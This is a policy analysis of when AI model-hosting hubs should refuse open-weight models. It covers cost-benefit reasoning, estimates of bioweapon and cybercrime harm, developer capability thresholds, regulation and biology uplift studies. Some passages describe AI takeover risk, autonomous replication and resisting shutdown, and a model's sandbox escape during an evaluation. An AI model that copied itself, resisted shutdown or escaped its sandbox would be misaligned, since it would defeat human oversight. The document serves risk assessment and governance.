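Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access, through a company's servers, to a model as capable as Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion to worldwide cybercrime damage, which they put at about $500 billion a year. Open weights could add more. The estimate is rough because the $500 billion baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the researchers chose most of the other inputs themselves, and they counted no benefit to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from low-skilled crime such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is strongest. If defenders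 cancelled three-quarters of that part, about $31 billion of the added harm would remain. They declined to give a figure for biology because they found the evidence too thin.

Now let B be the model's yearly benefit if it is freely available. Let m be the share of H that would vanish if the hub refused the model, and b the share of B that would vanish. A refusal prevents harm worth mH and destroys benefits worth bB. On consequences alone, hosting is defensible as long as

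bB ≥ mH

Suppose a model produces $10 billion of benefit and $20 billion of harm a year. If refusing to host it removes 10% of each, the refusal prevents $2 billion of harm and loses $1 billion of benefit, so the hub should refuse. If refusing removes 10% of the harm but 30% of the benefit, it prevents $2 billion of harm and loses $3 billion of benefit, so the hub should host the model even though it is just as dangerous.

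When m equals b, the two shares cancel out, and hosting is defensible exactly when B is at least as large as H. The same test determines whether the developer should have published the model. The right decision is therefore the same even for a hub with limited influence, although its decision matters less.

The share of benefit lost through refusal (b) may well differ from the share of harm prevented (m). A determined attacker will search other sites, ask in private forums and put up with a slow download, while a teacher or a small company may give up. Then b is larger than m, and the threshold for refusal rises. If b is three times m, the harm has to be more than three times the benefit before refusal makes sense. But m can also be larger than b, since ordinary users may be nearly as happy with a weaker model, while a misuser needs the particular ability it lacks. Releasing the model only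 to approved users may also keep b low, because people with legitimate work can still get it.

The value of m is the share of damage that a refusal prevents, which can differ from the share of attackers it stops. If the hub deters 30% of attackers, but they would have done only 5% of the damage, m is 5%. H should reflect the other models that exist, while m should reflect how easily people can find copies of this one. If an equally dangerous open-weight model already exists, attackers can switch to it, so H measured over that model is already close to zero. Choosing a low m for the same reason would count that fact twice.

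Williams and colleagues give reasons to think that one more source can matter even when an alternative is available. They were writing about companies that weaken their safeguards, but the reasons also apply to hubs. Bad actors may not know that another model can help them, or may find it difficult to switch, particularly from a closed model to one they have to run themselves. They can also do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. A famous hub with good search makes it easier to find, switch to and combine models, so even a model with close rivals can have an m above zero.

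m also depends on what other hubs do. Imagine that two hubs supply most downloads of a model. If either refuses alone, nearly everyone goes to the other and the harm falls by 10%. If both refuse, it falls by 60%. Each hub can truthfully say that its own refusal would achieve little, and together they leave most of the preventable harm in place. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the same trap among developers, where each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

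Some people reject the excuse that a harm would have happened anyway. In *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Krueger imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. A second laboratory that was just as careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues mention a legal parallel in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold every owner liable. The formula leaves out this kind of responsibility, so someone who thinks a hub shouldn't supply a weapon even when the buyer can get it elsewhere will want the hub to refuse at a lower level of harm than the formula gives.

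### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated H for biology in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that if models that did give amateurs significant help were available with open weights, there would be about 100,000 more expected deaths a year, "with a lot of uncertainty", than in a world with no such open-weight models and good safeguards on the closed ones.

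Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes. In nearly every year nobody would die, and in a very few a pandemic would kill millions. Greenblatt put deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and thought open-weight models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

Those inputs don't quite produce Greenblatt's total of 100,000 deaths a year. A 0.1% chance multiplied by 30 million deaths is 30,000 a year. To reach 100,000, either the chance has to be about 0.33%, which stretches "somewhat more", or the average pandemic has to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt says that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme outcomes contribute much of the average, and this could explain part of the gap. Every input is so uncertain that a factor of three doesn't discredit the estimate, but 30,000 fits his stated numbers better.

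He valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, including wider economic damage, so 100,000 deaths come to $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. To match the harm, they would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with a closed release of the same model.

If m were 10%, for illustration, a hub that refused to host such a model would avert 10,000 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth $10 billion to $100 billion. If b were also 10%, hosting would be defensible only if the model's total benefit reached Greenblatt's full $100 billion to $1 trillion. If b were 40%, a quarter of that would be enough.

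The result depends heavily on the number of attackers, which Greenblatt doesn't specify. Suppose ten people a year try to cause a pandemic, and the model raises each one's chance of killing 30 million people by 1 in 3,000. That gives his figure of 100,000 expected deaths. The table keeps that increase fixed and varies the number of people and m.

| Attackers a year | Expected deaths a year if freely available | Averted if m is 1% | Averted if m is 10% | Averted if m is 50% |
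|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

The smallest and largest results differ by a factor of 5,000. Two people who agree on everything a model can do could still disagree about hosting it because one assumes there is a single competent attacker and the other a hundred.

Past attacks are a poor guide to how much harm hosting adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI, relying heavily on how often similar events have happened. But those events happened in a world where, as *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the worry, the people able to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap. A model that gives people who want to use such a weapon the skills to make it could turn some who never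 attempted an attack into serious attackers.

One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that few terrorists can be trying to kill as many people as possible, because they could already do far more damage with simple methods than they do. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists greatly reduces the risk. But he said it was hard to be confident there wouldn't be a handful of slightly competent attempts, which would be enough to justify his low probabilities. He also worried that a widely reported attack might inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. Another reader thought the 0.1% figure was too low.

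### Why he would not campaign against release

Greenblatt nevertheless thought that publishing models at this level would probably do more good than harm, because it could help reduce a larger danger. He put the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open weights could help outside researchers make later systems safer, and they show the public what AI can do.

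If Greenblatt is right about the larger danger, 20% of the roughly 8 billion people alive is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open-weight models would only have to reduce that number by about 1 part in 16,000 to offset a year's 100,000 deaths.

The conclusion is fragile, because if open weights increased the larger danger by 1 part in 16,000, the same arithmetic implies that they would cause another 100,000 expected deaths instead of preventing that many. Greenblatt acknowledges that this could happen, because outside researchers can also use open weights to make AI more powerful. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so whether open weights save lives on balance is a matter of judgement. A reader also pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is typical, a hub could refuse to host the most dangerous models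 without hindering safety research much.

Greenblatt didn't campaign for release either. He called it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thought a company releasing such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But he advised people worried mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it, because they would be fighting the many supporters of open weights over releases that probably helped their cause. He preferred to press companies to test their models properly, keep their safety promises, remove virology from the training data and support better screening of DNA orders. He would consider open release harmful at higher capability levels.

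A hub that accepted all of this would count the reduction in takeover risk as part of B and would probably host the model. If it doubted the danger, or doubted that open weights reduce it, it would count only the ordinary benefits, which Greenblatt thought were smaller than the harm. He also wrote that open weights would have substantially lower benefits if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Controlled access through a hub could also lower those benefits, although it would do less for public awareness than open weights would.

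### When each release adds only a little

Suppose a hub refuses any model that adds more than 5,000 expected deaths a year over the best model already available for download. Ten models arrive over three years, and each adds 4,000 over the one before. The hub hosts them all, and together they add 40,000 expected deaths a year, although the hub would have refused a single model that added that many.

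*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let the overall danger rise unnoticed. This is often called the "boiling frog" problem. Krueger adds that developers can pass almost any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month together add about 10%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that nobody should justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. In Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer Z.ai and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend, but still use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs.

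Defenders of marginal risk can reply that later decisions cannot undo earlier releases. By the time a hub considers the tenth model, 36,000 of the 40,000 deaths come from models that people already have. Refusing the tenth can affect only the remaining 4,000, and with an m of 10% it averts 400. A hub that blamed the tenth model for all 40,000 would give up that model's benefits to avert deaths that refusing it cannot prevent.

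The reply is correct about the tenth model, but it is a poor defence of the hub's rule, which requires only that the added harm be small, not that the added benefit be larger. If every model had passed the test of bB against mH, the whole series would pass too, provided the harms and benefits simply added up. They may not, because defences that can handle a few attacks may fail under many, and each new model may replace the benefits of the last one instead of adding to them. A hub therefore has to judge its policy for the whole series in advance, as well as each model when it arrives.

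The earliest dangerous release deserves the most scrutiny. A reader made a related point to Krueger with an extreme example in which each AI developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, about 86% with two, and about 89% with three, so most of the danger comes with the first. Krueger accepted that his own count had been too simple, though he noted that it works better when each risk is small. For a hub, hosting the first model that gives amateurs serious help may add a great deal of harm, while hosting a close copy a month later may add almost none.

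The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before comparing models. With a ceiling of 20,000 expected deaths a year, the hub in the example would host the first five models and refuse the sixth. But other sites are not bound by the hub's ceiling. If one of them distributes the sixth model, the total exceeds 20,000 anyway, and refusing the seventh would again avert only about 400 deaths.

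At that point, better defences can do more than refusing to host a model, because they also reduce the harm from models people have already downloaded. Chen and Alaga want developers to be ready to lower the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Greenblatt thought much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from models that help experts design new weapons. In the example, a defence that halved every attacker's chance of success would avert 20,000 deaths a year once all ten models were out, fifty times as many as refusing to host the tenth.

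## Where have capability limits been drawn, and do they bind hubs?

A hub that wanted a capability threshold could start from an existing one. Large AI developers have published thresholds, and governments have begun to regulate the most powerful models. But the developers wrote their thresholds for models they control, and governments have put most of the duties on developers.

### The developers' own thresholds

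Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

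The higher threshold is about new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top programmes. With 2023 AI models, that team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A new model crosses the threshold if it lets the team go from design to use without such a specialist.

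Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards. A hub that copied the list would therefore have no threshold for cyberattack capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers hacking. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

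| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention |
| Cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
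| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

These levels may change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

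Meta's rules are the most relevant to hubs, since Meta has released model weights for years. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* classifies a model as "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of several listed attack scenarios. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skills succeeds at complex biological work. In another, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more to find. Meta will release a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

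Meta's testing requirements come close to barring the release of a high-risk model's weights, although Meta has no separate rule against it. Before an open release, Meta trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate its maximum capability there. It also assumes that attackers can retrain the model, so a safeguard can lower the risk rating only if it survives retraining, which refusal training usually doesn't.

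Earlier in 2026, Meta declined to release the weights of its model Muse Spark, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. In August, the company said it planned to release the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued at the time that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI.

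### "Cannot rule out" or shown to be able?

Two organisations could adopt the same threshold and still treat a model differently if one acts when it can't rule out a dangerous ability and the other waits until someone demonstrates it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It tightened security around the model, began monitoring everything its agents did, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter rules.

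OpenAI concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the threshold. By then the model had built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. It had also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

The September finding fits the written definition of Critical more closely, because that definition describes what a model can do. OpenAI added the precaution of acting earlier. Anthropic took a similar precaution for biology in 2025, when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help.

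Anthropic's thresholds also describe abilities, but from 2024 its policy required staff to make the case that a model was still far enough below them. Making that case became harder as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this conclusion depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Its current threshold for AI research can be met by an acceleration that the company either observes or expects.

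Meta combines the two approaches. For cyber, it first gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If the model's success rate over ten attempts is below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and doesn't release it until harder tests are complete. The first test is quite sensitive, because a model that solves a puzzle on only 13% of independent attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. To confirm the high rating, Meta looks for a demonstrated ability, such as breaking into a realistic company network without triggering an alarm.

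Suppose a hub receives 100 powerful models in a year, and 5 of them are dangerous enough to cross its threshold. Tests clear 80 models, demonstrate the dangerous ability in 3, and leave 17 uncertain, including the other 2 dangerous ones. If the hub refuses only the 3 models with demonstrated ability, it will host 2 dangerous models permanently. If it also refuses the 17 uncertain ones, it will keep out all 5 dangerous models but turn away 15 harmless ones.

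A developer can be cautious with less sacrifice than that. If OpenAI's August suspicion had been wrong, it could have relaxed its controls. A hub can reverse a refusal but not a release, so Meta's provisional rating suits hubs well. But somebody has to carry out the harder tests, or the provisional rating becomes a permanent refusal.

### A ladder of capability limits

The thresholds can be arranged roughly by how far a model goes beyond giving ordinary help. Models may not reach them in that order, since a model can be excellent at hacking and mediocre at biology.

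| Rung | Limits developers have drawn | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Help with known tasks | None of the three companies treats this alone as a reason to withhold a model | Little, if textbooks and older models give the same help |
| 2. Amateurs can make known agents | Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, OpenAI's High and Meta's high | Nobody can filter requests or close an account |
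| 3. End-to-end exploits | OpenAI's High and Critical for cyber, and Meta's high | Attackers and defenders can get the model on the same day |
| 4. Expert help with novel agents | Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, OpenAI's Critical and Meta's high | Few people could use the help, but nobody can choose which of them get it |
| 5. Acceleration of AI research | Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and OpenAI's High and Critical | Any company or state with enough computing power can use it |
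| 6. Autonomous replication | OpenAI studies this but has set no High or Critical level | A model can copy itself without first stealing its weights |

A model on the second rung gives a hub a fairly clear reason to worry, because it supplies something that many potential attackers lack. A model on the fourth rung helps fewer people, but they can do more damage. Similarly, Greenblatt expected DNA screening to stop most amateurs but not experts designing new weapons.

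For the fifth rung, Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If developers normally improved their models ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. A single person with a downloaded model probably couldn't achieve this, because AI research also needs enormous amounts of computing power, but a rival company or a government might.

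When a model reaches OpenAI's High level on this rung, OpenAI's rule is to protect the weights from theft. Publishing the weights would make that protection pointless, so the rule can't be adapted to an open-weight model by adding better refusals.

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to keep itself running, make copies, resist shutdown and obtain the money or computers it needs. Anthropic used to treat it as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" for further testing instead, because the company no longer thought the levels of this ability it had first considered required those safeguards. Anthropic's current list of capability thresholds has no separate threshold for replication.

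That may be reasonable for a company that guards its weights, since a closed model would have to steal them before it could copy itself elsewhere. An open-weight model could download its weights from a hub. It would still need computers to run on, and GLM-5.3, for example, needs powerful ones. But a hub can't assume that replication is as remote a concern for the models it distributes as for closed ones.

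### Z.ai's delay

The clearest case of an open-weight developer acting on a cyber threshold is Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3, although the company did not describe it that way. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but well behind it at turning them into attacks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company said it would release the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards.

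In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also planned a "trusted access" programme that would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. It started a project, Open Source Shield, to check selected open-source software for flaws and give the software's maintainers access to a model for defensive work.

Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days earlier than expected, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The head start therefore lasted 11 days.

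Security partners could have found some important flaws in those eleven days. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai credited its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. But Z.ai published that total on the day it announced the delay, so it doesn't include any flaws found during the delay. Eleven days is also enough time to make some urgent repairs, but not for much of the internet to install them.

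The delay helped the safeguards less. Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the released weights, and users can remove it. Similarly, a person who failed the trusted access programme's checks could wait for the weights and run the model anyway. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* therefore calls these guardrails temporary, unlike the lasting restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their strongest hacking models.

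Z.ai decided when the model was ready for release. It published the model's scores on two hacking tests, but the accounts of the release mention no score that would have blocked the release and no outside body with the power to block it. Z.ai had also named a target date before the assessments were finished. Testing before release is most valuable when a bad result can prevent the release. If the weights will be published whatever the results, a delay can only give people time to prepare.

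Even so, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying a release of weights before. He took the delay as a sign that China was getting better at handling open-weight risks. Wagner is well placed to judge but not disinterested, since Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote a risk management framework together.

OpenAI had similarly postponed its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in July 2025 for extra testing. According to Centre for Future Generations researchers writing in Transformer, OpenAI trained a version to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models, and went ahead with the release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. In both delays, the developer chose the test, judged the result and set the release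 date. A hub that accepts such a delay as enough relies on the developer's judgement.

### What governments require

US policy in 2024 was to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. That July, the NTIA advised the government not to limit the availability of weights for the time being, but to collect evidence, develop benchmarks and thresholds, and prepare to act if the added risks became large enough. Possible actions included restricting access to some models. The advice created no duty for hubs.

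The advice depended on how weak models were at the time. The NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the same report, found that no model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than internet sources did. It warned that this could change if models got much better at multi-step reasoning or were trained on confidential weapons-related data. It also called for research comparing misuse of closed models with misuse of modified open ones, taking the attacker's expertise into account.

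Less than a year later, OpenAI said its models were approaching the High level for biology. The NTIA's finding is therefore out of date, but its advice still makes sense, because the agency made it conditional on the evidence. Supporters of neutral hosting can fairly cite the 2024 report to argue that restrictions should require evidence, but not to show that today's models are harmless.

The Trump administration's June 2026 executive order on covered frontier models evidently didn't settle how to treat open-weight models. In mid-August, Axios reported that the administration still appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models.

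The June 2026 export restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went much further, but it applied to closed models. The government limited access to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API* reports that Anthropic took both models offline for all users. By August, vetted organisations had access to Mythos, according to Baptista and Chen.

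The order didn't require hubs to do anything because none of them had the weights. A similar order against an open-weight model would have to stop the developer or the hubs from distributing it. Restrictions on closed models can also lead customers to hubs. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the restriction took effect, and companies worried about losing access to an American model had an obvious reason to try it.

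The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules, which apply to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply if the provider releases the weights under a free and open licence, along with information about the model's design and use.

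This exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models as posing one. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Providers of open-weight models have the same duties, although protecting against theft has little purpose once the weights are public.

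The 10²⁵ figure measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. A smaller model trained intensively on hacking could fall below it, and a huge but harmless one could exceed it. The figure is better for deciding which models to examine than for limiting what a hub should host.

The Act does not impose these duties on a site that only stores someone else's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the company that uploads a model to a repository as the provider, not the one that runs the repository. Hugging Face can be a provider of models it develops itself. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

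Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require hubs to deal with reports of illegal content, though governments can't require them to monitor everything they store. Being good at finding software flaws doesn't make a lawful model illegal content. So neither EU law makes a hub check a model's abilities before hosting it.

### Why a developer's threshold doesn't fit a hub

When a developer's model crosses a capability threshold, the developer usually adds safeguards and still sells it. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber capability level but still planned to release it. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more attacks, installed monitors that can stop a task, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. A hub that distributes weights has no equivalent for most of these measures.

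OpenAI lists three ways to show that a malicious user can't cause severe harm with a model: the model reliably refuses, monitors will catch the user in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Refusals and monitors don't protect downloaded weights, so a hub can only try to control who gets access. By OpenAI's reasoning, a model at the High level shouldn't be available to everyone as open weights.

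Anthropic's rules lead to a similar conclusion. Anthropic recommends that developers of models above its lower weapons threshold make a strong argument that neither ordinary use nor "theft of model weights" will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Posting the weights publicly lets anyone download them, which is a larger concern than a single theft.

But a hub's threshold for refusal may be higher than OpenAI's High if refusing a model would remove a larger share of the model's benefits than of its harm. OpenAI also measures how much a model helps with biology against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, so a new model could count as High while adding almost nothing to what people can already download.

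A hub also knows less about a model than its developer does. OpenAI can test a version that rarely refuses, train it further, bring in biologists, and commission laboratory studies. A hub receives the model files and whatever documentation the developer chooses to include. It could run automated hacking tests on the model, but it would probably need outside experts to judge how much the model could help someone make biological weapons.

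Derivatives make the work harder. Meta presumes that a model with minor modifications has the same risk rating as the original, and OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a modified version of a model that was below High. A hub could avoid a great deal of testing by adopting the same presumption, but it would need exceptions for modifications that add dangerous knowledge. The NTIA's report quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on Evo, a model of DNA that someone trained further, less than a month after its release, on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. The center's point was that other people can later add a dangerous ability that the developer left out.

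Some of the developers' procedures may transfer to hubs better than their thresholds do. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must admit this publicly, the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and its own safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. At Anthropic, the board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the risks other companies already create. A hub could adopt a similar rule for models it hosts mainly because other sites do. It would have to state that reason publicly and get approval from someone outside the team that wants the downloads.

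### Release in tiers

The Centre for Future Generations proposes release conditions that get stricter as models become more capable. In Transformer, its researchers suggest that evaluators ask whether a model at a given capability level is safe to release under present conditions, or what extra safeguards would make it safe. In high-stakes fields, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. The researchers compare this to restricted medical databases and acknowledge that it would need careful design.

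A hub could apply the idea to the ladder by hosting models on the first rung as it does now, holding back a model with strong hacking abilities from the public while defenders use it, and giving a model that helps amateurs make pathogens only to approved laboratories. Hugging Face already has the access controls, so it would mainly need reliable checks on applicants and a way to decide which models require them.

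Verifying who gets access is a weaker safeguard for downloadable weights than for a closed model, because a laboratory can keep or leak the files. One careless recipient could make the checks on all the others worthless. For the most dangerous models, a hub could let approved researchers run the model on the hub's machines instead of downloading it. The researchers would lose some freedom to modify the model, but the hub could still revoke their access.

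Because the proposal emphasises present conditions, a limit can also rise. The researchers want more rigorous screening of DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity for power grids and other critical systems alongside any release rules. A model too dangerous to publish while DNA companies fill orders without screening them might become acceptable once they all screen. A hub using tiers would therefore need to revisit its refusals when defences improve, as well as when new models arrive.

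## How much do open-weight models help someone make a biological weapon?

A hub that sorted models into tiers would need to know which models could help an amateur make a pathogen. Researchers have tested this by questioning the models, giving people problems to solve at a computer, and having people do laboratory work. Models do extremely well on the questions. People with models do much better than people without them on the computer problems, but in the laboratory the gain has been small and may be zero.

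### From intent to harm

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to plan the attack, acquire the materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. A language model is most obviously useful for planning, which is mostly reading and writing. Acquisition also depends on suppliers, who can refuse to sell. In the laboratory, the attacker has to work by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and figure out why. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and struggle to write down.

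People who doubt that AI adds much danger in biology think a lack of tacit knowledge stops most attackers, however good the advice they get on the other stages.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that an attacker's inexperience is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. The three write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also built several of the tests described below, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Their claim is a judgement about what beginners could do, and a trial can check it.

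### Models that outscore experts

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the test's original 2025 study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. The experts could look things up but could not ask colleagues or a language model, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question in this format.

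Open-weight models now do this well too. In November 2026 the American developer Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, and tested it alongside 12 others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for four tests of biological knowledge.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Human experts | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | Below 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
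| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | Below 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 100 | Below 31% | 61% (Beam) |

On the pathogen test, all 13 models beat the experts, and the weakest scored 48.3%. The comparison with humans is rough because on some of these tests each expert answered only questions matched to their own field. But the margins are so wide that choosing different experts would be unlikely to reverse the result.

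These scores measure how well a model answers questions. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and none of the four tests involves a person trying to use the answers.

### People with models, at a computer

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before releasing its closed model Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those with the model reportedly scored 2.53 times as high as a control group without it. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to strengthen the model's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues caution that earlier trials had as few as eight to ten participants and usually tested one model at a time. Participants in Anthropic's trial also only wrote plans, so the result doesn't show a 2.53-fold rise in successful attacks.

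Zhang and colleagues ran a broader trial. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training and some programming experience did longer computer tasks, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Participants with AI could use several leading closed models from mid-2025.

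Across eight tests, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort, and a few found questions from two public tests online, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large effect.

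Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. Someone with more practice might gain more.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar gain in planning. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as almost five times more likely, which overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the AI group did, or 3.4 times the rate. If half the internet group had succeeded, it would mean about 82%.

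AI also helps people with training in biology. When Anthropic tested its closed model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even their best plans were not fully workable. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The typical attacker to worry about may therefore be a former biology student rather than a novice.

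### People with models, in a laboratory

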